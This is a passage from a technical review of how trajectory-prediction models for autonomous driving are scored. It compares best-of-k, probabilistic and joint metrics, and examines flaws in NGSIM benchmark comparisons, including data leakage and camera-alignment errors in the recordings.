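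On a highway, averaging the possible futures is often harmless. If a driver might brake gently or hard, the average is moderate braking, which is a reasonable prediction. When Mercat and colleagues looked for the best way to spread several constant-velocity predictions on NGSIM traffic, they found that varying the speed helped but varying the direction did not. Most of the averaging on NGSIM therefore probably combines different speeds, and the van problem arises mainly in lane changes, which are less common.

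### Scoring the best of k paths

The most common remedy is to let the predictor give k paths and score only the one closest to the recorded path:

minADE_k = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ [(1/T) × Σₜ eⱼ(i, t)]

minFDE_k = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ eⱼ(i, T)

Here eⱼ is the displacement error of path j, and minⱼ takes the lowest value among the k paths. In the van case, a predictor that gives one path on each side has a minFDE_2 of zero, so predicting a path towards the van no longer gives the best score.

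Many networks also train this way. In each example, the training algorithm adjusts only the predicted path nearest the recorded one. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) call this method winner-takes-all in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*. Each path then settles on the average or median of the futures nearest to it. Some averaging remains if there are more distinct futures than paths.

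Adding paths to a prediction can only lower these scores or leave them unchanged, even if the extra paths contain no information. Suppose a car could end up anywhere on a 40 m stretch of road with equal probability, and a predictor spaces k guesses evenly along it. The average distance from the car's final position to the nearest guess is 10/k m, which is 10 m for one guess, 1.67 m for six, 0.5 m for 20 and 12.5 cm for 80. A minFDE of half a metre could therefore come from an excellent predictor or just from many guesses. The Argoverse 2 and Waymo benchmarks use six guesses, pedestrian studies usually use 20, and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* uses 80.

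Mercat and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on real traffic. They replaced the single constant-velocity prediction with six that differ only in speed, and gave each a probability. These are the results at 5 s:

| Score at 5 s | One path | Six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Final error of the closest path (minFDE) | 4.99 m | 2.28 m |
| Miss rate | 71% | 30% |
| Final error of the most probable path | 4.99 m | 5.14 m |
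| RMSE of the most probable path | 6.70 m | 7.15 m |
| Final error weighted by probability | 4.99 m | 6.99 m |
| NLL | 4.44 | 5.39 |

The six paths contain no extra information about what any particular driver will do. Even so, minFDE fell by more than half, and the miss rate was well below the 44% of Deo and Trivedi's six-manoeuvre network. Every other score in the table got worse, although Mercat and colleagues thought better estimates of the spread around each path would improve the NLL.

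They called the minimum overly optimistic because selecting the path "requires the knowledge of the future trajectory". But they also thought the most probable path and the weighted average were too pessimistic, since both penalise futures that could easily have happened. They thought these scores put bounds on the error but do not determine its exact value.

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) tests a model that plans a heavy truck's own path. The paper labels its best-of-16 scores "oracle" for the same reason. It picks the best path separately for each score, so its minADE and minFDE can describe different paths. Wang and colleagues instead define minADE as the average error of the path that ends closest to the true endpoint, which can give a higher value.

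The value of an oracle is easier to measure when software plans the ego vehicle's own motion. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving*, examined a planner that generates several candidate paths and selects one. The benchmark combines collision avoidance, progress, comfort and other criteria into a score out of 100. The best candidates averaged 99.21, but those the planner selected averaged 93.67, slightly below the human drivers' 94.8.

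This is only an analogy. A planner has to commit to one path for the ego vehicle, but it can allow for several futures for a surrounding vehicle, for example by staying clear of both sides of the van. That is probably the best argument for best-of-k scores, since they measure whether any of the predicted paths was close to the real one. However, they don't penalize the other k − 1 paths. If those paths spread into every lane, the planner may brake for cars that were never going to pull out. *VISTA* (2025), a paper on predicting the paths of several pedestrians, likewise describes minADE and minFDE as biased towards models that sample broadly.

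Some researchers average the error over all the sampled paths instead of taking the minimum. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, for a predictor that draws 20 possible paths. They had drone recordings of 1,374 lane changes around crashed vehicles in Nanjing. The driver had to let at least one gap go before merging in 79% of these, compared with 22% of ordinary voluntary lane changes, so several futures were often plausible. They chose the average because nobody can identify the best path in advance, and because a predictor can score well on the minimum through occasional "lucky" samples.

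But averaging the error over samples brings back part of the original problem. In the van case, a predictor that draws "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time has an average error of 0.6 × 2.80 + 0.4 × 4.20 = 3.36 m. A predictor that always draws "left" scores 2.80 m. The first predictor has the correct probabilities but scores worse than the second, which never predicts what 40% of drivers do. *VISTA* calls the averaged ADE a faithful measure of accuracy over the whole distribution, which this example contradicts.

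### Hits, misses and average precision

With k paths, a case counts towards the miss rate only if every path ends outside a set window around the recorded endpoint. Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a radius of 2 m, while Waymo uses a rectangle that is aligned with the vehicle's direction and sized according to its speed. In the van case, the average prediction counts as a miss every time, as it should. Like minFDE, though, the miss rate improves with more guesses and doesn't depend on their probabilities.

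A simple way to include the probabilities is to add (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the closest path. This is Brier-minFDE, the main score on Argoverse 2. With one accurate path on each side of the van, the correct 60:40 split has the lowest average penalty, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while an overconfident 90:10 split adds 0.33. But the penalty cannot exceed 1, so giving almost no probability to what happened raises the score no more than an extra metre of endpoint error would.

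Ettinger and colleagues brought average precision to the Waymo benchmark from research on detecting objects in images. The software sorts all the predicted paths in the test set by their probabilities and works down the list from the most confident. At each step it calculates precision, the share of paths so far that hit their window, and recall, the share of vehicles whose window has been hit so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

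Suppose ten drivers approach the van, and six go left while the other four go right. The predictor gives "left" 60% and "right" 40% each time. Its ten "left" paths rank first because they have the higher probability, and six match what the drivers did, so precision and recall are both 0.6. After the ten "right" paths are added, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. The average precision is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. A predictor that gives only "left" scores 0.36, and one that predicts a path into the van scores zero.

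Mean average precision (mAP) repeats this for each type of recorded path, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, and averages the results. If two predicted paths fall within the same window, mAP counts the less confident one as a false alarm, while soft mAP ignores it.

### Scoring the whole distribution

NLL can be computed without choosing a path. It is the average of −ln f over all test cases, where f is the probability density the predictor gave to the recorded position. To apply it to the van case, suppose drivers' positions scatter around each option in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The table gives the NLL for four predicted distributions, three of which use the correct 0.5 m scatter.

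| Predicted distribution | Average NLL |
|---|---|
| 60% left, 40% right | 1.40 |
| 99% left, 1% right | 2.57 |
| One wide bell curve centred 0.7 m left | 2.66 |
| Left only | 39.9 |

The true distribution always has the lowest expected NLL, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The last row shows how severe the penalty for overconfidence can be. A severe penalty seems appropriate for driving, given that Zoox traced its 2025 recall to an overconfident prediction.

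Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) object in *Joint Metrics Matter* that NLL gives no credit for plausible futures that the recording does not contain. This is true of any single case, but if a large test set contains enough similar situations, some drivers will go left and others right, so a predictor that allows for both will score better overall than one that allows for only one.

The more practical drawback is that NLL is hard to interpret. It isn't in metres, and it can be negative. Differences between values do have a meaning. If Deo and Trivedi used natural logarithms, the 0.29 between their two versions means that the manoeuvre version gave the recorded positions a geometric mean density about a third higher. But switching from metres to feet adds 2.38 to the NLL of a position. Mercat and colleagues retrained Deo and Trivedi's simplest network and got almost the same RMSE at 5 s,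 6.26 m against 6.27 m, but an NLL of 3.79 instead of 4.99. The NLL gap is about 1.2 at all five horizons, which suggests a different formula rather than different predictions. NLL values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers calculated them in the same way.

### One network, two sets of results

Distance scores and window scores reward different sets of predicted paths. Placing several paths close together in the most likely area lowers minFDE, because one of them will probably be very close to the actual path. A second path in the same window does not improve soft mAP, so spreading the paths out is a better strategy for that score. Knoche and colleagues describe how predictors built for Waymo often generate 64 candidates and delete those too close to one with higher confidence. Some research groups train separate networks for different scores.

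Knoche and colleagues showed how large the effect is with a single network. They trained it on NLL, so that its output was a probability distribution, and then used two methods to choose six paths from that distribution. One method aimed at hitting windows and the other at small distances. On the Waymo test set, the results were:

| Aim when choosing the six paths | Soft mAP (higher is better) | minFDE | Miss rate |
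|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting windows | 0.50 | 1.33 m | 9.0% |
| Small distances | 0.16 | 1.03 m | 12.0% |

The window version beat every competitor in the comparison on soft mAP, and the distance version beat them all on minFDE. Both versions used the same network weights, so a 30 cm difference in minFDE doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have learned different things about traffic.

The choice of paths also changed which training method scored better. On the validation data, the networks' direct outputs had a lower minFDE with winner-takes-all training (1.05 m) than with the best NLL training (1.22 m). When they instead chose the paths to suit the score, NLL training had the lower minFDE (1.02 m against 1.08 m). They argue that researchers should train for a good distribution and choose the paths only at evaluation. Their results so far cover only Waymo, and in early trials on Argoverse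 2 the same training method seemed prone to overfitting.

### Several vehicles at once

All these scores can also mislead when a planner has to deal with several vehicles together. Suppose a recording shows one car merging onto a highway while another, already on the highway, slows to make room. A predictor gives two possible scenes. In scene A, the merging car pulls in and the other keeps its speed, so they collide. In scene B, the merging car waits and the other slows for no reason. Each scene predicts one car's position exactly and the other's with an error of 10 m.

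Marginal scoring takes the best path for each vehicle separately. It takes the joining car from scene A and the other car from scene B, and arrives at a minFDE of zero. Joint scoring averages the errors within each scene before choosing the best scene, so it gives 5 m. The only difference in the formulas is the order of two operations:

marginal: average over vehicles of (minimum over k scenes)

joint: minimum over k scenes of (average over vehicles)

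The joint error can never be lower than the marginal one. Ettinger and colleagues argue that the popular marginal scores encourage researchers to build models that predict each vehicle independently.

Weng and colleagues measured the difference for seven existing predictors of pedestrian motion, using recordings from five locations. Each case had 3.2 s of history, 4.8 s of future and 20 predicted scenes. They also changed the training of two of the predictors to include the joint error. The table shows average results in metres for the three predictors that did best on the joint score and for the two modified versions.

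| Predictor | Marginal minADE | Joint minADE |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.219 | 0.428 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.384 |
| View Vertically | 0.267 | 0.408 |
| AgentFormer with joint training | 0.245 | 0.357 |
| View Vertically with joint training | 0.292 | 0.392 |

MemoNet had the best marginal score but came third of the seven on the joint score. In Weng and colleagues' averages, joint minADE is 1.1 to 2.0 times marginal minADE, though they describe joint errors as about twice the marginal ones. The ratio depends heavily on crowding. MemoNet's joint error was about a fifth higher than its marginal error at the location with 1.4 people per case, but nearly three times as high at the one with 26. With so many people, 20 predicted scenes are unlikely to include one that is right for everybody, so joint errors from places with different amounts of traffic aren't directly comparable.

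Joint training cut AgentFormer's joint error by 7%. It also cut the mean collision rate, the share of predicted pedestrians who collide with someone, from 6.3% to about 5.3%, which is still about ten times the 0.5% rate in the recordings. The evidence that lowering joint error reduces predicted collisions is mixed. Joint training lowered View Vertically's joint error by 4%, but its collision rate rose from 7.7% to 8.8%. A second collision rate for AgentFormer in the same table also rose, from 14.8% to 15.9%, though the table's heading and caption are inconsistent about which rate is which.

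These results are for pedestrians, who can pass much closer to each other than cars can. Marginal and joint scores also diverge in other settings. In *SRA* (2026), which predicts the movements of sports players, an added module improved one model's marginal errors on American football but worsened its joint errors in all three runs.

The main driving benchmarks now score both marginal predictions, which treat each road user separately, and joint predictions, which cover several road users together. In Waymo's interactive challenge, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, a predictor gives six joint predictions for a pair of interacting road users, and mAP is the main score. Ettinger and colleagues also defined an overlap rate for Waymo, which measures how often the predictor's highest-confidence scene contains a collision. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*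 (2026) reports both single-vehicle scores and scores for whole predicted "worlds" on Argoverse 2. Marginal prediction is still more popular, according to the dissertation *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), because it takes less computing and is easier to evaluate.

*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) points out that joint distance scores still test interactions only implicitly, which makes them hard to interpret. In the highway example, a joint error of 5 m could mean that the predictor sent the wrong car first, or that it got the order right but misjudged both speeds. The paper therefore also counts how often at least one predicted path matches the recorded mode, regardless of the distance in metres.

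## How models are compared on NGSIM, and what limits the comparison

Most published RMSE results for highway predictors come from NGSIM, a public set of recordings. A paper on a new model typically lists its results beside those of older models, with the lowest numbers in bold. This comparison is good evidence when one research group has run all the models on the same cases, but much weaker when the results come from different papers, because the test cases, inputs and formulas often differ. The recordings also contain position errors of a metre or more, so a gain of a few centimetres is hard to interpret.

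### Two stretches of highway in 2005

NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) was a US government programme that recorded vehicle paths for research on traffic simulators. It covers four sites, but prediction researchers mostly use the two highways. On 13 April 2005, seven cameras on the roof of a 30-storey building filmed the I-80 in Emeryville, California (Coifman and Li, *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras for vehicle tracking*, 2024). The footage yielded 5,648 vehicle paths from three 15-minute periods on about 500 m of road (*Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, 2008). Eight cameras filmed the US-101 site on 15 June 2005, from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. (*Comparison of Different Methods for Time Sequence Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). At both sites, software extracted ten positions per second for each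 vehicle from the video.

Most of the traffic in NGSIM was slow. *NOVA* (2026), a study of car-following behaviour, classifies 97% of the dataset as congested and gives a median speed of 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Scenes like the earlier one, where a car travels at 30 m/s behind a slow truck, would be rare in these recordings. RMSE on NGSIM therefore mainly measures how well a model predicts motion in congested traffic, and models may rank differently in other traffic. For example, in *SIREN-Bench*'s scenes with emergency vehicles, BAT, one of the better models on NGSIM, had more than twice the RMSE of the constant-velocity baseline.

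### The 2018 protocol and its results

Deo and Trivedi held out a quarter of the vehicle paths from each 15-minute period for testing. They cut the paths into 8 s segments, with a new segment starting every tenth of a second. Many later papers use the same 3 s of history and 5 s of future, though often with a different share of the data held out. These were the RMSE results in metres:

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
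|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 4.78 | 6.68 |
| C-VGMM + VIM | 0.66 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 4.24 | 5.99 |
| GAIL-GRU | 0.69 | 1.51 | 2.55 | 3.65 | 4.71 |
| LSTM, own motion only | 0.68 | 1.65 | 2.91 | 4.46 | 6.27 |
| Social LSTM | 0.65 | 1.31 | 2.16 | 3.25 | 4.55 |
| Convolutional social pooling | 0.61 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 4.37 |

The last three rows are the most informative because they compare three versions of the same network that treat neighbouring vehicles differently. The network is an LSTM, which reads a vehicle's positions one after another. The version that ignores the neighbours was only 6% better than constant velocity at 5 s. The social LSTM, which adds the neighbours' motion, cut the error by another 27%. This makes sense in a queue, where each driver mostly reacts to the car in front. An odd choice of test cases is unlikely to explain such a large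 difference, because it would have affected all three versions.

The last step, from 4.55 m to 4.37 m, is small, but an experiment in the same paper gives better evidence for convolutional pooling than this 18 cm difference. Both networks place the neighbours on a grid around the predicted vehicle. The social LSTM learns about each grid cell separately, while convolutional pooling reuses what it learns in one cell for the cells next to it. To test whether this matters, Deo and Trivedi removed every training case with a vehicle in an odd-numbered cell of the predicted vehicle's lane, and every test case with a vehicle in an even-numbered one. The social LSTM's error rose almost to that of the LSTM without neighbours, while the error with convolutional pooling rose less.

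### Results from 2025 and 2026

Errors at 5 s have fallen since then. The table below gives the RMSE in metres for four recent models on NGSIM and on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. CiT is the model from *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*. *STRAP* (2025) presents a network that gives more weight to risky neighbouring vehicles. The STRAP values in the table are calculated from its reported percentage gains over STDAN, an older network. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates how cooperative each driver is and uses that estimate to generate paths.

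| Model | NGSIM, 1 s | NGSIM, 5 s | highD, 1 s | highD, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | 0.37 | 3.51 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| SocialTraj | 0.32 | 2.85 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| X-TRACK | – | – | 0.10 | 2.16 |
| CiT | 0.43 | 3.23 | 0.12 | 2.43 |

On highD, each of these four models had the lowest 5 s error in its own paper's comparison, but those errors range from 0.91 m to 2.43 m. A range this wide suggests that the papers tested the models on different cases or calculated the error differently, though some of the models may really be much better than others.

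CiT's error of 3.23 m at 5 s was the best NGSIM result in its table, but the table didn't include GISNet. That 2020 network had the same reported error at 5 s and a lower one at 1 s (0.33 m, compared with CiT's 0.43 m). Either the best models made little progress between GISNet and CiT, or the two tests were not equally hard.

*X-TRACK* reports only that its model performs comparably to the best existing models on NGSIM. The model's RMSE was about 24% lower than that of a network called GSTAN at 1 s, but 13% higher at 5 s.

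Errors on the two datasets can't be compared directly either. In STRAP's results, a constant-velocity model, which extends each vehicle's path in a straight line, has an RMSE of 6.25 m at 5 s on NGSIM and 3.86 m on highD. The error is 38% lower on highD even though the model is the same.

On highD, CiT's error at 5 s is more than twice SocialTraj's. CiT's headline result of 1.06 m looks almost equal to SocialTraj's 1.04 m because CiT's figure is again the mean over five horizons, while SocialTraj's is for 5 s alone.

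SocialTraj's value may not be what it seems, though. The RMSE formula that Zhou and colleagues print averages over all the time steps up to the horizon. If they used it as printed, the values of 1.76 m at 4 s and 2.85 m at 5 s on NGSIM would both be pooled, and the squared errors would satisfy

5 × 2.85² − 4 × 1.76² ≈ 28 m²

Taken literally, the printed formula would give an RMSE of 5.3 m within the last second, making SocialTraj worse near 5 s than the 2018 networks. It seems more likely that SocialTraj calculated the RMSE separately at each horizon, as the papers it compares with did, but the formula leaves some doubt.

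Percentage gains depend heavily on the chosen competitor. Zhou and colleagues report a 67.7% lower error at 1 s on NGSIM, from 0.99 m to 0.32 m. The 0.99 m is the error of S-TF, the strongest competitor at 5 s but the weakest at 1 s, where even a constant-velocity model has a lower error. Compared with PiP, which has an error of 0.55 m at 1 s in the same table, the gain is 42%, which is still large.

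### Models that receive part of the future

A fair comparison also requires that all models get the same information. In the 2018 table, GAIL-GRU got more than the others. It controlled one vehicle at a time while all the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, so its input included the neighbours' actual movements during the 5 s it was predicting. Deo and Trivedi copied its scores from the original article and pointed out this advantage. Both of their networks that use neighbours still had lower errors at every horizon despite having less information, which makes their result more convincing.

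In some newer tables, the new model receives information that the others do not. *PiP* (2020) gives its network the ego vehicle's path over the next 5 s, reduced during testing to one position per second. This is sensible, because a self-driving car has a planned path and could use the model to predict how others would react to it. NGSIM contains no self-driving cars, however, so *PiP* treats one of the recorded vehicles as the ego vehicle and uses the path its driver actually took. CiT does the same. SocialTraj also receives a "planned" ego path, which on these recordings is presumably the recorded one.

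The ego vehicle's recorded path contains more information than a plan. Suppose the car in front brakes after 2 s and the ego driver brakes in response. A plan made at the start would not include that reaction, but the recorded path does, and five positions are enough to show it. A network could then infer that the car in front had slowed down, using a clue it would not have on the road.

CiT's accuracy could depend heavily on using the ego vehicle's future motion. In CiT's own experiments on NGSIM, a simpler version that used only the neighbours' past motion, without the ego vehicle's future, had an RMSE of 3.83 m at 5 s, compared with 3.23 m for the full model. Five of the ten older models in the table had a lower RMSE than the simpler version. On highD, the simpler version's RMSE was 3.42 m, higher than that of every older model with a 5 s result.

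The simpler version also lacks other parts of the network, some of which only work with the ego vehicle's future, so the extra input alone doesn't explain the difference. Adding that input without those parts lowered the error on NGSIM only from 3.83 m to 3.66 m. But the experiments include no version of CiT that gets the same information as most of its competitors and beats them.

SocialTraj seems to depend less on the ego path. Without it, the ADE of SocialTraj's best path on NGSIM rose from 0.28 m to 0.32 m, still below the 0.35 m of S-TF, which does receive the ego path. Zhou and colleagues report this test only for best-path scores, so the effect on RMSE is unknown.

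### One model, several published scores

Published NGSIM scores differ even for the constant-velocity baseline, which should make papers easier to compare because everyone can run it. Mercat and colleagues list their own RMSE for this baseline beside those from Deo and Trivedi and from a 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues, and STRAP reports a fourth set.

| Constant-velocity results | RMSE at 1 s (m) | RMSE at 4 s (m) | RMSE at 5 s (m) |
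|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.48 | 4.72 | – |
| STRAP | 0.59 | 4.44 | 6.25 |
| Deo and Trivedi | 0.73 | 4.78 | 6.68 |
| Mercat and colleagues | 0.75 | 4.80 | 6.70 |

The largest constant-velocity error at 1 s is 56% above the smallest, while at 4 s the difference is only 8%. Part of the gap at 1 s may come from the starting speed, which Xu and colleagues estimated from ten positions per second instead of five. They also used a different part of NGSIM. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a network appears useful at short horizons. Convolutional social pooling had an error of 0.61 m at 1 s, which was 16% lower than the constant-velocity error in its own table but higher than the constant-velocity errors reported by STRAP and by Xu and colleagues.

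The reported scores of neural networks also differ between papers. The social LSTM has an RMSE of 4.55 m at 5 s in the 2018 table and in CiT's, but 4.37 m in SocialTraj's. SocialTraj lists the same 4.37 m for convolutional pooling, so its table doesn't show the advantage that Deo and Trivedi reported for convolutional pooling at that horizon. On highD, STRAP lists STDAN at 1.22 m at 5 s, whereas *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists it at 1.66 m. This 44 cm difference is larger than the 31 cm improvement over STDAN that STRAP reports.

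Other rows are identical across papers, such as the one for a network called WSiP. CiT, SocialTraj and *Addressing Corner Cases* all list its values on NGSIM as 0.56, 1.23, 2.05, 3.08 and 4.34 m. Retraining a network from a different random start would rarely reproduce five values to the centimetre, so at least two of the papers probably copied the row. Copying saves work and avoids the risk of training a competitor badly, but the comparison is only valid if the new model is tested on the same cases with the same formula.

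Comparisons of NLL are even worse, probably because of the differing formulas mentioned earlier. Deo and Trivedi give constant velocity an NLL of 7.76 at 5 s, while Mercat and colleagues give it 4.44. If NLL values were comparable across papers, the second result would mean that constant velocity beats convolutional social pooling, which had 4.51 in the 2018 table. In CiT's table, convolutional social pooling has an NLL of 5.48. CiT has the best value in that table, 5.04, but this would be among the worst of the neural networks in the 2018 table.

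Sharing code makes results much easier to compare. Mercat and colleagues prepared their data with Deo and Trivedi's published code, and the RMSEs of the network they retrained were within 6 cm of the 2018 values at all five horizons. This suggests that the protocol is reproducible and gives a rough idea of how much retraining the same network can change a score.

### Many cases, few vehicles

Mercat and colleagues tested on more than 1.5 million segments, but consecutive segments from one vehicle share 7.9 of their 8 s, so they are almost the same case. The test set is therefore less able to detect small differences between models than 1.5 million independent segments would be. A quarter of the I-80 paths is about 1,400 vehicles. If US-101 supplies a similar number, the test set contains roughly 3,000 vehicles with about 500 segments each.

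This makes the statistical uncertainty much larger. In the earlier constant-velocity results, individual errors at 5 s had a standard deviation of about 4.5 m. With 1.5 million independent cases, the standard error of the mean would be less than half a centimetre. But at the median speed, a vehicle is visible for a little over a minute, long enough for about eight segments that do not overlap. That leaves between 3,000 and 24,000 independent cases and a standard error of about 3 to 8 cm. The true standard error may be larger still, because all the drivers in a queue react to the same wave of braking.

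Two models tested on the same cases can be compared more precisely than this, because a hard case usually raises both models' errors. Suppose their errors differ by 5 cm on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 m across vehicles. With 3,000 vehicles, the standard error is 1.8 cm, so the 5 cm difference is probably real. With 471 independent cases, the size of X-TRACK's NGSIM test set, the standard error is 4.6 cm, and chance could easily explain the difference. Readers can't do this calculation for the tables discussed here, which don't include the standard deviation of the difference.

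When segments overlap, similar ones can end up in both the training and the test data, and a network can then do well by memorizing instead of predicting. Deo and Trivedi split the data by vehicle path, and *Flash* (2022) splits it by vehicle number, which keeps each driver's path in one set. For SocialTraj, Zhou and colleagues describe cutting the paths into 8 s clips and then dividing the processed data 7:1:2. They don't mention keeping each vehicle's clips together. If they assigned the clips at random, SocialTraj may have been trained on other parts of the same trips it was tested on.

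Splitting by vehicle does not fully separate the training and test sets either. A test vehicle's neighbours may be training vehicles in the same queue at the same moment, so the training data may include how a wave of braking continued through that queue.

*Protocol before progress* (2026) provides the best measurement of such leakage among these sources, though for ships rather than cars. It retrained several predictors of ship movements on different splits of the same data. When the same ships could appear in both training and test data, errors fell substantially for the two systems that used absolute positions. One of these systems stopped improving on the validation data after 14 rounds of training when no ship appeared in both the training and validation data. With random splitting, it was still improving at round 29 because the routes it had memorised also occurred in the validation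 data.

Leakage may affect highway predictors less, because all the vehicles follow the same road and there are no individual routes to memorise. Deo and Trivedi also measure positions relative to the predicted vehicle, so the network can't simply look up a location. The ship results show that leakage can be large, but they don't establish how large it is on NGSIM.

Data can be split more strictly, by recording or by location. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), which predicts the motion of five vehicles driving in a row, trains on highD recordings 1 to 45 and tests on recordings 51 to 60. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) trains on four of the highD locations and tests on the other two. Its task is to recognise lane changes, but the same split would also work for predicting positions and would show whether a model works on roads outside its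 training data.

### False movements in the I-80 recordings

Splitting the data differently cannot correct errors in the recorded paths. The seven I-80 cameras each covered one section of the road, and their views overlapped. When the NGSIM team joined the sections, it assumed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended. Coifman and Li show a moment when a vehicle is completely visible in the sixth camera while its rear is still visible in the fifth.

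The NGSIM data have measured overlaps of 3.5 to 12 feet (1.1 to 3.7 m) at the six boundaries between cameras. NGSIM counts this distance twice, so a vehicle seems to jump forward as it crosses a boundary. Suppose a car drives at a steady 8 m/s across a boundary with a 1.5 m overlap. If smoothing spreads the extra distance over one second, the car appears to speed up to 9.5 m/s and then slow down. A constant-velocity prediction that starts during that second could end up about 7 m too far ahead after 5 s.

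To check the whole recording for this effect, Coifman and Li plotted the median speed and acceleration of all vehicles against their position on the road. In most lanes, speeds peaked near each camera boundary, where real drivers have no reason to accelerate. When they traced the vehicles again from the original video and aligned the cameras with a better aerial photograph, the peaks disappeared.

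They also developed a way to find such errors without a photograph. It takes the last 25 feet of each vehicle's path in one camera and the first 25 feet in the next, and tries many possible gaps or overlaps between them. For each, it fits smooth curves through the paired pieces, then keeps the gap or overlap with the best overall fit. After they corrected the camera positions, the method's errors were below 1%.

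The same method showed that the cameras had slightly different scales. Matching one camera to the next required scaling distances by factors from 0.97 to 1.05, depending on the lane and the pair of cameras. If the scale changes by 3% at a boundary, a car travelling at a constant 7.7 m/s will seem to change speed by 3%, which shifts its recorded position by more than a metre over 5 s.

Other faults affect particular vehicles and situations. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+ Neural Networks* (2022) attributes misplaced trucks and buses to the assumption that everything in the picture lies flat on the road. Under that assumption, the top of a truck seen at an angle is placed further from the camera than it really is. The paper also reports tracking errors in almost every shockwave (a wave of braking that travels backwards through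 a queue), where good predictions are especially important.

Coifman and Li's new version contains 2,506 vehicles, 23% more than the 2,034 in the original. The extra vehicles are those NGSIM left out because they were already on the filmed stretch when the video began or still there when it ended. Their absence affects prediction mainly near the start and end of the recording, where the input to a network that uses neighbouring vehicles shows empty road where there were cars.

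The new version covers only the first of the three I-80 periods, about 17 minutes of video. It mostly keeps NGSIM's original sideways positions, so it does little to correct errors in lane changes. The study examined only I-80, so it doesn't show whether the eight cameras on US-101 have the same problem.

### What a perfect predictor would score

Mercat and colleagues point out that even perfect predictions would have errors above zero on NGSIM, because the recorded paths are partly wrong. The measurements from I-80 make it possible to estimate how far above zero. At the median speed, a vehicle covers about 39 m in 5 s, and there are six boundaries on roughly 480 m of road. About half of all 5 s futures therefore cross one. The root-mean-square size of the six overlaps is about 2.1 m, and since only half of the cases are affected, the RMSE over all cases is

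√(0.5 × 2.1²) ≈ 1.5 m

A predictor that gave the true future position of every vehicle on I-80 could thus still have an RMSE of about 1.5 m at 5 s. This estimate is rough because it uses one speed for all vehicles and ignores the scale errors, which may partly cancel the overlaps or add to them. If half of the test cases came from US-101 and had no such errors, the RMSE would be about 1.1 m. The best published scores are around 3 m, so recording errors probably account for a noticeable part of them, though not the largest part.

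Random noise has a simpler effect. If it is independent of the prediction error, the squares add up:

measured RMSE² = true RMSE² + noise²

*PrognoseNet* (2020) applies this idea to Argoverse, an urban dataset. The researchers fitted smooth curves to the recorded paths and found that the recorded positions were 0.46 m from the curves on average. They treat this as the lowest ADE any predictor could reach. It may be an overestimate, because real movements that the curves smooth away also count as noise. Random noise of that size would affect scores at 1 s far more than scores at 5 s. A measured RMSE of 0.55 m at 1 s would correspond to a true error of 0.30 m, but 3.23 m at 5 s would only fall to 3.20 m.

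The false jumps at camera boundaries, however, happen at the same six places for every vehicle, in both the training and the test data. A network that receives a vehicle's position on the road could learn to predict them. Even a network that receives only relative positions might learn to, since its input includes the vehicles ahead, which appear to speed up at the boundary first. Its RMSE would then fall below that of the perfect predictor, and part of its advantage would come from predicting these false jumps. An RMSE table doesn't show whether this has happened, but testing the same models on Coifman and Li's corrected paths would help to find out.

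If one group trains two models several times on the same data, and the new model's gain over the other is larger than the variation between runs, the new model is probably better at predicting these recordings. If it is also better on corrected paths, it is probably better at predicting the traffic itself. A gain of 5 cm over a number copied from another paper shows very little, because published constant-velocity results differ by 27 cm at 1 s and 45 cm at 5 s.

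Rounding can also affect the comparison. STRAP reports a 33.3% lower error than STDAN at 1 s on highD, a reduction from 0.06 m to 0.04 m. Because both values are rounded to the nearest centimetre, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 18% to 46%. At 5 s on NGSIM, STRAP's gain is only 3.8%, but that is 14 cm, a much larger improvement in position than the roughly 2 cm on highD.

### What later recordings fix

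HighD avoids the boundary problem because one drone films the whole stretch of about 420 m, so there is no second camera to align. It also has many more vehicles than NGSIM, with 110,000 recorded at six locations. A car travelling at 30 m/s crosses 420 m in 14 s, and test cases can start during only about 6 s of that time, compared with about a minute for a typical car on NGSIM. The cases are therefore spread over many more drivers. However, Zhou and colleagues describe highD's traffic as sparser, so it is less useful for testing predictions in dense queues.

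Better recordings don't guarantee comparable tests, as the range from 0.91 m to 2.43 m on highD shows. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* prepares its highD data similarly to X-TRACK to keep the comparison fair, and both use 2,747 test cases. The Argoverse 2 and Waymo benchmarks prevent most differences in splits and formulas by fixing the test cases and scoring every entry on a central server that keeps the recorded futures hidden. But sensors on moving cars recorded these datasets, so the paths have a different kind of measurement error.

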